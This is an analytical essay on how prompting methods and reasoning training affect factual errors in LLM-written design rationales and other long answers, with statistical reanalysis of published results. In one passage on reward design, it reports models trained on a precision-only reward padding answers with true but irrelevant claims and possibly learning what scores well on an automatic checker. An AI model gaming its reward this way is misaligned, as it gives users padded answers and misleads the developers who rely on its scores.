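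Longer texts can have a higher share of errors. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) asked a model for biographies of different lengths and measured the share of correct facts. It was about 94.5% in biographies of 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at around 500. For descriptions of other topics, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9% between 100 and 500 words. If accuracy also falls with length in design rationales, a plain prompt that asked for more arguments would have raised the share of misleading ones.

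The credit the template deserves therefore depends on which arguments the models added. Many of these must be disadvantages, since the plain prompt produced so few. A specific disadvantage, such as the time separate processes need to exchange data, is useful and could have been wrong, while a generic one like "increased code complexity" is much less likely to be wrong.

Measures of factual precision have the same problem. *Core* (2024) suggests that a model could get a high score by stating facts obvious to anyone in the field or repeating the facts it is most likely to have right. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that VeriScore, a claim checker that searches the web, gives credit for supported claims even if they are irrelevant or repeated. For methods that produce long responses, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on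 biographies and by 11 to 15 points on another set of prompts. The architecture study has no such filter, so every correct but marginal argument lowers the misleading share.

The totals also don't show whether new errors replaced old ones. The template might have corrected ten false advantages and introduced six false disadvantages, which would also leave four fewer misleading arguments. In that case, Zhou and colleagues' explanation that weighing both sides prevents some errors would be right about the advantages, but the template would also have created a new source of errors. Or the template might have left nearly all the false advantages in place and added disadvantages too general to be wrong.

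Zhou and colleagues published the generated analyses along with their dataset, so someone could test these possibilities by calculating the share of advantages and the share of disadvantages that are misleading. If about 3% of the advantages are misleading with both prompts, the template made the models no more accurate about the points they would have made anyway.

### Per argument, per analysis or per unmatched argument

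The size of the template's effect depends on what the misleading count is divided by.

| | Plain prompt | Template | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading arguments | 71 | 67 | 42 |
| Per 100 arguments | 3.12 | 2.32 | 1.58 |
| Per 100 arguments the experts did not make | 4.29 | 3.04 | 2.15 |
| Per 100 analyses | 14.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 |

The template's error rate is 26% lower than the plain prompt's when measured per argument, but only 6% lower when measured per analysis. The choice of measure matters much less for the agents, whose rate is 49% lower per argument and 41% lower per analysis.

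Arguments that the experts also made automatically count as insightful, so only the other arguments could have been labelled misleading. This is a good reason to leave the matched arguments out. Among the unmatched arguments, the template's misleading rate is 29% below the plain prompt's. This is slightly better than its result across all arguments, because a larger proportion of the template's arguments are unmatched.

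The study's abstract gives 1.59% to 3.24% as the misleading share of unmatched arguments, those the experts did not mention, but these are percentages of all arguments. The correct range for unmatched arguments is about 2.2% to 4.3%. The same sentence gives 64.45% to 69.42% as the helpful share of unmatched arguments, but with the plain prompt, reviewers judged 1,473 of the 1,654 unmatched arguments helpful, or 89%. The abstract therefore understates both the helpful and the misleading shares of unmatched arguments.

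OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar gap between error rates per claim and per response in a newer model. The test used conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. Individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. If "23% more likely to be correct" means that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%, about a quarter more claims per response would explain the discrepancy. That is close to the template's 27% increase in the number of arguments.

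Two measures can rank models in opposite orders. An OpenAI chart compares GPT-5 with older models on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, using three measures: the share of wrong claims, the share of responses with at least one major error, and the number of correct claims per response.

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
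| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o when measured by claims but slightly less accurate when measured by responses. This is probably partly because o3 made more claims, which gave each response more chances to contain an error. Its errors may also have been more serious, since only major errors count against a response, unlike in the claims column.

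OpenAI has published different sets of error figures. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reported both the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. A month later, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported the share of responses with any error and the share that repeated the specific error a user had reported. Rates per response alone don't show whether a model became more accurate or just wrote less.

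The architecture study's totals give only an upper limit on how many analyses contained a misleading argument, because one analysis can contain several. If no analysis had more than one, the share with a misleading argument would be 14.2% for the plain prompt and 13.4% for the template. If the misleading arguments were concentrated in a few analyses, both shares would be lower, and either method could have the lower one.

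Texts that contain nothing to judge can distort an average too. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* assigned a precision of zero to any response without a checkable claim, which lowered the precision of one method, FAITH, from 0.781 to 0.101 on one set of prompts. The architecture study avoids this problem because it adds up the arguments for each model before it calculates a share. An analysis with 14 arguments therefore counts for more than one with three.

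### What happened to the uncertain arguments

The number of uncertain arguments rose from 110 with the plain prompt to 131 with the template. It rose for every model except gpt-4-0613, which had 23 both times. There were about 110 with the agents.

The plain prompt produced 181 misleading or uncertain arguments, and the template produced 198. A team that wants to check or remove every argument a reviewer couldn't confirm would therefore have more work with the template. As a share of all arguments, misleading and uncertain ones still fell from 7.96% to 6.87%. For gemini-1.0-pro, however, this share rose slightly, from 8.2% (36 of 438) to 8.3% (48 of 578).

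Zhou and colleagues attribute the uncertain arguments mainly to missing context, such as a project's code and earlier versions, which none of the three methods supplied. They also see some value in these arguments, which can prompt an architect to investigate a point further. That is reasonable for an architect who has time to investigate, but other readers are left with a claim that may be false.

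Some of the uncertain arguments presumably were false. Suppose that a fraction *u* of them would have turned out to be wrong if the reviewers had known more about the projects, and that the fraction was the same for both prompts. The number of wrong arguments would then be:

plain prompt: 71 + 110 × *u*

template: 67 + 131 × *u*

The template and the plain prompt produced the same number of wrong arguments if *u*, the fraction of uncertain arguments that were wrong, is 4/21, or about 19%. If *u* is higher, the template produced more. But even if every uncertain argument was wrong, a smaller share of the template's arguments would be wrong than of the plain prompt's.

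A reviewer slightly more willing to call a vague claim misleading could therefore have reversed the result for the count, but not for the share.

### Whether the fall could be due to chance

A model that answers the same prompts again will not make exactly the same mistakes, so some difference between two methods is to be expected even if neither is better. A two-proportion test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one. It divides the difference between the two shares by its standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance:

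z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the misleading shares of the two methods, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of arguments, and p is the share in both sets of arguments combined. For the plain prompt and the template, p is 138 of 5,158, or 2.675%:

z = (0.03121 − 0.02324) / √( 0.02675 × 0.97325 × (1/2,275 + 1/2,883) ) ≈ 1.76

A z of 1.76 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08. If the two prompts had the same misleading share, a difference at least this large would appear in about 8% of such comparisons. The result is suggestive but misses the usual 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.7 percentage points to a rise of 0.1.

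The result also depends on a few labels. The p-value would be below 0.05 if the reviewers had labelled three of the template's 67 misleading arguments uncertain, and about 0.15 if they had labelled four more of the template's arguments misleading.

The agents' result is much clearer. Their share differs from the plain prompt's with a z of about 3.6 and a p-value below 0.001. The difference between the agents and the template is borderline, with a p-value just under 0.05.

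By the same kind of calculation, if both methods produced misleading arguments equally often per analysis, 138 of them would split at least as unevenly as 71 to 67 about 80% of the time. The four fewer misleading arguments are therefore no evidence that the template prevents errors. For the agents, a split at least as uneven as 71 to 42 would occur less than 1% of the time.

All of these calculations treat the arguments as independent, but they are not. Five models analysed the same 100 decisions, and one misunderstanding can lead to several wrong arguments in a single text. The p-values are therefore only a rough guide. They suggest that the agents' lower error rate is not due to chance alone, but this is less clear for the template's lower error rate.

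### Choosing between the share and the count

The share of misleading arguments is the better measure for a reader who wants to learn as much as possible and can tolerate a few mistakes. With the plain prompt, the models wrote about 29 correct arguments (insightful or helpful) for every misleading one. With the template they wrote 40, and with the agents about 60. If an analysis exaggerates how much faster a cache will make the online shop, the shop's engineers may still make a sensible decision if the other points are correct and include the risk of outdated prices. They would have less information to base that decision on if the analysis contained the same exaggeration but fewer correct points.

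The count is the better measure when one error can do serious damage. If the analysis falsely claims that the caching software encrypts everything by default, the shop may store customers' data without encryption. Adding two correct arguments about speed and maintenance would lower the misleading share of the text, but it would not make the data safer.

A lower share of misleading arguments also makes each one harder to find. A reviewer would read about 32 arguments from the plain prompt for each misleading one, 43 from the template and 63 from the agents. For 1,000 decisions, the plain prompt would produce about 4,550 arguments, 142 of them misleading, and the template almost 5,800, 134 of them misleading. A team that checks every argument would do about a quarter more work with the template and have nearly as many errors to correct. It would also end up with more correct arguments, which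 makes the extra work useful if the team wants a thorough analysis.

If a team publishes the texts without checking them, the template hardly changes the number of errors that reach readers. Its benefit is then mostly broader coverage.

Some researchers combine accuracy and coverage in one score. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses F1@K, which combines factual precision with recall. The recall is similar to VeriScore's, except that K is the number of correct facts a user would like to have.

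For a reader who wants six correct arguments (K = 6), the plain prompt scores 0.81 and the template 0.93. For a reader who wants four, they score 0.98 and 0.99. These scores leave out uncertain arguments and assume that every analysis in the architecture study contained the average number of correct and misleading arguments for its prompt. Nearly all of the template's advantage at K = 6 comes from recall, because precision is about 0.97 with the plain prompt and 0.98 with the template. The score depends mostly on how many arguments the reader wants, and it would hardly change if the template had produced four more misleading arguments than the plain prompt instead of four fewer.

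## Does written reasoning make other long answers more accurate?

The models wrote a total of 138 misleading arguments with the plain prompt and the template, too few to tell whether the template made the models more accurate. Other researchers have tested written reasoning on thousands of questions about medicine, science and general knowledge. Most of these questions have short answers, but a few experiments measured the accuracy of long answers.

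Some experiments prompt an ordinary chat model to write out steps. Others use a reasoning model, which is trained to write them without being prompted. Results for one don't necessarily apply to the other, because this training changes much more about a model than whether it writes steps.

### How steps help and harm

One question in TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions, is which country the Malaysian town of Limbang separates into two parts. A model that answers at once may name the wrong country. If it first writes that Limbang is on the island of Borneo and then lists the other countries on that island, it is more likely to arrive at Brunei. Writing these steps helps the model retrieve a fact it already had. The same thing may have happened in the .NET example, where a list of disadvantages included the time that processes need to exchange data.

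But the model could also write that Limbang lies on the Indonesian border and conclude that the answer is Indonesia. Each added step could be false, and later steps may build on the error. If each of six steps has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that all six are true is 0.98⁶, or about 89%. The items in a list of disadvantages depend on each other less than the steps of a proof do, so one false item leaves the rest intact, but it can still cause an error in a conclusion that weighs the whole list.

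Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, explain why the harm is greater for facts than for mathematics. A mathematical problem usually contains everything the model needs to derive the answer, but a factual question depends on the model's memory. If that memory is uncertain, longer thinking adds no evidence, and the model may instead confuse similar names or reason its way to an unfounded association.

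### Telling an ordinary model to write steps

Meincke and colleagues asked models each of 198 science questions 25 times per prompt. "Think step by step" generally raised the average scores of non-reasoning models compared with an instruction to give only the answer. Scores rose 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-4o-mini's 4.4% gain could be due to chance.

The steps also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that a model answered correctly all 25 times rose by 10.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell by 17.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. An invented example shows how consistency can fall while the average rises. Without steps, a model answers an easy question correctly 25 times out of 25 and a hard one 5 times. With steps, it answers the easy question correctly 22 times and the hard one 15 times. Its average rises from 60% to 74%, but it no longer answers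 either question correctly every time.

These gains probably overstate how much a pros-and-cons template would help a team. The comparison prompt prohibited any explanation, while the plain prompt in the architecture study let the models write at any length. An instruction to explain helps less when a model already explains its answers.

Kim and colleagues, whose annotators marked errors in texts about hospital cases, also tested prompts on medical questions designed to provoke hallucinations. Some questions have no correct option, some are nonsense, and some require the model to give a research paper's title from its database number. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, so a model with 60 right answers out of 100 scores (60 − 0.25 × 40) / 100 = 0.50.

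Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced hallucination in various models. Newer models started with high scores and made moderate but consistent gains. A later version of the paper reports that hallucination fell significantly in 86.4% of comparisons and that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 87.6% to over 97%. This is the most favourable evidence for prompting models to reason in steps, although many of the questions are traps, which a model is more likely to detect if it examines the question first.

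Kim and colleagues also describe chain-of-medical-thought, which resembles the pros-and-cons template. To write a report on an X-ray or CT scan, the model first identifies the anatomy, then looks for signs of disease, and then combines its findings into a diagnosis. This reduced the most serious hallucinations by 38% compared with ordinary report generation. The result is relevant because a radiology report is a longer text and the steps determine its content. However, the model can check the scan at every step, while a model that follows the pros-and-cons template has only a description of the problem and the decision.

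Chain-of-thought prompting worked less well when the answer was in a document. In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 962 questions about patients' hospital discharge summaries. One chain-of-thought prompt told the model to extract evidence from the summary and then answer, and another told it to answer first and then explain. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the reference, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with the majority of three medical students 94% of the time.

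| Model | No steps | Evidence first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 76.9% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1% | 86.5% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 87.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% | 93.7% | 94.3% |

Extracting evidence first lowered accuracy for four of the five models. Most of the differences are small enough to be chance, but their direction is awkward for the idea that steps improve the answer. An explanation written after an answer can't change it, so the evidence-first prompt should have done better. It did so for only two models, by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. (The DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B are reasoning models, so they may have reasoned before answering whichever prompt they received.)

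Having the model revise its answer helped more. In Liao and colleagues' method, the model looks for the most significant error in its first answer, rewrites the answer with the help of a similar example, and keeps the new version only if it doesn't seem worse. This raised accuracy for four of the five models, by 5.0 points for the DeepSeek model and by 1.0 to 3.9 points for the other three. BioMistral-7B, which struggled to follow the instructions, lost 3.0 points. The method takes roughly two to four times as long as producing a single answer. It resembles what the reviewing agent did in the architecture study, where the agents reduced the number of misleading arguments far more than the template did.

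### Reasoning models and long answers

Prompted and trained reasoning may work differently. In a test of factual recall, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes availability (roughly, whether a model can produce a fact at all) from robustness (how dependably it does so). Models trained to think improved on both when they were thinking. Prompting models to reason step by step made more facts available to Google's Gemma 3 models but made their recall less robust, and it helped GPT-4.1 only modestly. The models also differ in size and training data, so the paper treats this pattern as suggestive.

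Chen and colleagues found that two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were less accurate on long factual answers than similar models that don't reason. They used six sets of prompts that call for long answers, such as biographies and explanations of a concept, and checked each claim against web search results with VeriScore. The lower accuracy is the opposite of what we would expect if training makes the difference.

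| Model | Reasoning model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | No | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 44.7% | 27.0 |

Chen and colleagues call the share of unsupported claims the hallucination rate. It was 13 percentage points higher for QwQ-32B than for Qwen-2.5-32B, and 10 points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3. In both pairs, the reasoning model had lower precision on all six sets. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, but the same checker was used for both models in each pair.

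QwQ-32B's answers contained about a quarter more supported claims, but also roughly twice as many unsupported ones. DeepSeek-R1's answers had lower precision and fewer supported claims. When GPT-4o judged general quality, it still preferred QwQ-32B's answers 68% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 55% of the time. Readers who judge answers by their general impression could easily make the same choice.

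Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens because developers trained these models mainly to solve mathematical and programming problems and paid less attention to facts. Later reasoning models don't all write less accurate long answers. In OpenAI's figures for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the share of wrong claims was about half as large for gpt-5-thinking as for gpt-5-main, although these are separate models, so the gap may not be due to reasoning alone.

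### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues also tried to train a model to reason about facts. They started with Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model from Meta, and had it imitate reasoning that had led to accurate answers. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to the same question, a formula scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The formula was:

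reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims in the answer, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ determine how much detail and relevance matter. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Suppose an answer contains 40 claims, 30 of them supported, and the judge prefers it. With λ at 0.01 and μ at 0.1, precision contributes 0.73 (30/41), detail 0.03, and relevance 0.10, for a total of 0.87.

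Without the second and third terms, a model can raise its reward in ways that make its answers worse. Rewarding precision alone favours short answers, and also rewarding detail favours correct facts that nobody asked for, as in the answer about Leon Wildes. Chen and colleagues trained versions of the model with different weights on the three terms to see what each term does.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
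|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision had no relevance term, and the judge ranked its answers lowest. It had learned to add general statements that were true but irrelevant. These raise precision, just as thin points like "increased code complexity" lower the share of a design rationale that is misleading.

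Chen and colleagues' main result is a 23.1-point reduction in the hallucination rate. In their abstract, they attribute it to a reward that combines precision, detail and relevance, but the model that achieved it had λ set to zero, so only precision and relevance counted. With all three terms, the reduction was about 22 points. Even with λ at zero, the formula slightly favours detail, because the 1 added to T lowers the precision score of a short answer more than that of a long one. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.50 for precision, while one with 29 claims, all supported, scores 0.97.

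The number of unsupported claims per answer fell by about half, from 22.1 to 10.8, while the number of supported claims rose. This is a much clearer improvement than the template's, which came mostly from longer texts. Because precision is a share, it can hide differences in the number of unsupported claims. The version with a high weight on detail had only about one point lower precision than the main version, but its answers contained 17.0 unsupported claims instead of 10.8.

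The improvement doesn't show how much the written reasoning contributed, since the model learned to reason and to avoid unsupported claims in the same process. VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final scores, and no person checked the answers, so the model may partly have learned what scores well on VeriScore. One change in the reasoning is easier to interpret. While models trained on mathematics and code often calculate, backtrack and verify their own steps, the new model more often summarised, defined and compared, as an engineer does when weighing two designs.

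### Why the training method matters

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on TriviaQA and on SimpleQA, a set of harder factual questions. They sorted the models by how developers had trained them:

- Models that first imitated examples of long reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning became more accurate. All four improved on both tests, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points.
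- Models that went straight to reinforcement learning mostly became less accurate. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA.
- Models that only imitated the reasoning of stronger models also lost accuracy on average. A small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 63.2% to 47.2% on TriviaQA.

Yao and colleagues trace many of the errors to models that repeatedly rephrased the same flawed idea or gave an answer that didn't match the reasoning they had just written. This mismatch was a particular problem for models trained only by reinforcement learning, which may have learned the format of reasoning without connecting it to the answer. In both of the weaker groups, the models' confidence also became a less reliable indicator of whether their answers were correct.

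DeepSeek-R1 is one of the models that improved, scoring 28.5% on SimpleQA compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek-V3 did better than DeepSeek-R1 on long answers in Chen and colleagues' tests. Length may explain part of the reversal. A model can use all its reasoning to get the single answer to a quiz question right, but when an answer has fifty claims, it can give little reasoning to each and also has to decide which uncertain claims to include.

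But length can't be the whole explanation, because Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found more hallucination in reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, on three other tests that don't require a long text. In one of them, a model has to judge which of two answers to a question is correct. Li and Ng examined 200 cases in which DeepSeek-V3 was right and DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, and found that most of the errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. Since they picked only cases where DeepSeek-R1 did worse, the sample can't show how often reasoning steps help.

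Li and Ng blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. A model that reaches the right answer through a false step gets the full reward, so training reinforces the false step too. They instead score each sentence of the reasoning 1 if the available evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise, then add the average score to the reward for the answer. Chen and colleagues' reward, by contrast, checks only the claims in the final answer.

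### Right answers that thinking overturns

Written reasoning can raise average accuracy while introducing many new errors. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3 models on TriviaQA with thinking on and off, and counted the answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

| Model | Right without thinking | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.7% | 12.3% | 5.4% | 31.6% |
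| Qwen3-8B | 52.2% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.2% | 10.2% | 6.3% | 65.1% |

Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy by about 4 percentage points, but 19% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With thinking, the model got about one in seven of the questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Some of these changes are presumably random, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. However, the reasoning behind the answers that became wrong often contained remarks like "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure", which suggests that the model had the correct fact and then rejected it.

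To discourage this, Wang and colleagues trained models on groups of answers to the same question, some with thinking and some without. They rewarded an answer with thinking only to the extent that it scored above the group's average, so thinking earned no reward when a direct answer was just as good. This made the models more accurate on factual questions without making them worse at mathematics.

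If the architecture study's totals hide a similar exchange, it could be worth reading a second analysis written without the template to see where it differs from the first.

### More and less reasoning in the same model

Comparing the same model with different amounts of thinking avoids the differences between models that complicate most of the results above. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports such comparisons for four commercial models. The table shows their results on SimpleQA with little or no thinking and with thinking. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that a model declined any question it got neither right nor wrong.

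| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 62% → 64% |

All four models got more questions right with thinking, but two of them also got more wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 58% of the questions when thinking was off and 30% when it was on. It gave many more answers with thinking, and they were about as reliable as before. On FRAMES, a second test whose questions combine several facts, thinking raised the share of questions GPT-5 got right from 14.6% to 64.9% and the share it got wrong from 10.4% to 15.4%. Among the questions it answered, though, the share it got wrong fell from 42% to 19%.

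The paper concludes that thinking reduces hallucination for most models. It measures hallucination as the share of all questions answered wrongly, which fell in only four of the eight combinations of model and test. The share of given answers that were wrong fell in seven. For a technical analysis, the first measure corresponds to the number of misleading arguments and the second to the share of arguments that are misleading. More reasoning could lower one and raise the other.

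Questions about things that don't exist test whether a model declines to answer when it should. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real terms and names to invent more than 60,000 plausible ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Any model that explains one is hallucinating. They ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Between low and medium effort, the hallucination rate fell from 54.8% to 41.0% on questions about what an invented term means, and from 72.7% to 43.9% on questions about where the thing is or was discovered.

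So more reasoning effort did not produce more hallucination, but this result comes from one model and covers only the answers it finished. At medium and high effort, GPT-OSS-20B often reached the length limit before it gave an answer. If this happened most often with the most confusing terms, the finished answers would make medium effort look better than it was.

Jung and Gonen also note that the two reasoning models they tested did worse overall than the ordinary ones. The models compared are unrelated, and Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model, had a higher rate (87.3%) than either reasoning model on questions about the meaning of a term.

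Newer models still have this problem, and its frequency depends heavily on how the question is worded. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google released in 2026, hallucinated in 6.3% of cases when asked whether an invented term exists, but in 41.6% when asked what it means. The second question assumes that the term exists, just as the third step of the pros-and-cons template assumes that the decision has disadvantages. The template's assumption is much safer because nearly every design has some, but a model that continues the list after naming the real ones may start to invent others.

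*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) compares the same models with and without thinking on a long-form writing task in which the prompt supplies the facts. The models must write a text from a given set of claims without adding unsupported ones. Thinking improved the results on nearly every version of the task for three models with 32 billion parameters, including QwQ-32B.

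QwQ-32B thus did worse than a similar ordinary model when it had to remember the facts, but when it was given the facts, it did better with thinking than without. Together with the results for Qwen3 and the commercial models, this suggests that the poor precision in Chen and colleagues' comparison came less from writing out reasoning than from what the model learned or forgot during its reasoning training. Alternatively, models trained to think may do unusually badly when they can't, which would make thinking look more helpful than it is.

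### From facts to technical judgements

Technical analyses contain the kind of facts that these experiments test. For example, whether a caching program encrypts data by default has one answer, which is in the program's documentation. A reasoning model will probably recall such facts more often with thinking than without. Thinking may also make it answer more often when it can't recall the fact, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and an engineer would rather read an admission of uncertainty about encryption than a confident guess.

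Other claims are judgements. For example, whether separate .NET processes are worth the time they spend exchanging data depends on how much data this application exchanges and how often. VeriScore would either ignore such a judgement or count it as unsupported, so a model trained on Chen and colleagues' reward would get little or no reward for making it well. The model could score higher by replacing the judgement with textbook facts about processes. Only the reward's relevance term discourages this, and it depends on a language model detecting that the answer doesn't address the question.

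Judgements also lack the feedback that makes reasoning models strong in mathematics, where a program can check thousands of solutions during training. To check a judgement about which of two designs performs better, someone would have to build and measure both, and the result would hold for only one application. Developers can train models on engineers' opinions instead, but engineers disagree and can be wrong for the same reasons as the model.

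The experiments also count errors differently from the architecture study. Almost all of them score only the final answer, so if a model writes a false step in a science question but picks the right option, its answer is still marked correct. In the pros-and-cons template, the engineer reads the steps as part of the analysis. A model might write in Step 3 that separate processes can't share a database, which is false, and then ignore the point in Step 4. A test that scored only the conclusion would miss the error, but a reviewer in the architecture study would count it as a misleading argument, and an engineer might rule out a good database because of it.

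## Why error rates are hard to compare across prompting methods

Reviewers in the architecture study applied the same labels to every text, and the misleading share was 3.12% with the plain prompt and 2.32% with the template. This difference is not a reliable measure of chain-of-thought prompting's effect, because the two prompts differ in more than their steps and the figures come from one wording of each prompt, one run and five models that are now old.

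### Several changes in one template

The template adds four things to the plain prompt: an instruction to think step by step, a fixed order of steps, a request for disadvantages, and a request to weigh them against the advantages. If the request for disadvantages accounts for the entire difference in error rates, a team could add that one sentence to its usual prompt and leave out the rest.

A two-by-two experiment could separate the steps from the drawbacks. Each model would analyse each decision with four prompts:

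| | No request for drawbacks | Request for drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | Give the design rationale. | Give the design rationale, weighing the decision's advantages against its disadvantages. |
| Steps | Think step by step: understand the decision, list the reasons for it, then give the design rationale. | The pros-and-cons template |

Zhou and colleagues tested only the prompt with neither the steps nor the request for drawbacks and the prompt with both, so their results can't separate the two effects. Suppose the misleading share were 3.1% with neither, 2.4% with only the request for drawbacks, 3.0% with only the steps, and 2.3% with both. The request would then lower the share by 0.7 percentage points with or without the steps, while the steps would lower it by only 0.1 points. If the share were instead 3.1% for every prompt except the one with both, and lower for that one, only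 the combination would help.

In the table, the request for drawbacks includes the weighing, because a model can't weigh drawbacks it hasn't considered. A fifth prompt that asks for both lists but no weighing would show whether the weighing matters.

Asking for drawbacks also makes the texts longer, which lowers the share of misleading content even if the number of errors stays the same. All the prompts could therefore ask for the same number of arguments, perhaps six, so that the share and the count rise and fall together. This would add some padding to analyses of simple decisions, where a model may run out of good points after four.

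Researchers already use this kind of design for other tasks. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) varied the instructions that GPT-5 received for interpreting a citation in a scholarly text. It crossed a four-step and a one-step prompt with three ways of nudging the model, which made six versions. The researcher predicted that the four steps would steer the model towards particular readings. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) crossed five two-way choices, so it needed 32 prompts for the same set of tasks. Each additional two-way choice doubles the number of prompts, which is practical when software scores the answers but much less so when people label every argument.

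The agents differed from the plain prompt in even more ways, with a web search, a reviewer, a limit of six aspects and up to 20 calls to the model. Any of these could explain their lower error rate, though the search may have added errors. Retrieved material caused an error in *GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026), which used agents to turn meeting transcripts into architecture decision records. One record stated that an online game had to support 500 concurrent connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Nobody had said this in the meeting. The figures came from another project's record, which the agents had retrieved as background.

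Researchers could find out which part of the agents reduces errors by removing the search and the reviewer one at a time. They could also let the model with the plain prompt use some of the extra calls to check and revise its analysis. If one round of revision achieves most of the reduction in errors, a team has little reason to pay for the other calls.

### Baselines that already contain reasoning

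The measured benefit of a prompting method also depends on what the model does without it. Studies of chain-of-thought prompting usually compare it with a direct answer, but many models write out their reasoning even when the prompt asks only for an answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons of this kind. In 16 of them, the model was free to write out its reasoning even when asked for a direct answer.

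Ariel and colleagues therefore measured the gain from chain-of-thought prompting against two baselines:

- For the requested baseline, the prompt asks the model to give only its final answer, without any working.
- For the forced baseline, the researchers write the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stop the model after at most 16 more tokens, which leaves almost no room for reasoning.

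On one question about dividing 10 by a fraction, a model asked for only the answer wrote 84 tokens, including its working, and got it right. When the researchers wrote the start of the answer for it, the same model wrote 12 tokens and got it wrong.

The main experiment tested 29 open-weight (downloadable) models with up to 35 billion parameters on school mathematics, competition mathematics, and a set of logic and language tasks. Ariel and colleagues counted an answer as long if it exceeded 16 tokens. With the requested baseline, 43% of answers were long on each of the two mathematics tests and 32% on the logic and language tasks. Even when the prompt added "Do not show any working under any circumstances", about a third of answers were long.

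A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning, since some models only restate the question. A language model read a sample of the answers and found a reasoning step in 63% of the long answers on school mathematics, 68% on competition mathematics and 44% on the other tasks. So roughly a quarter of all the requested answers in mathematics contained reasoning that the prompt had told the model not to include.

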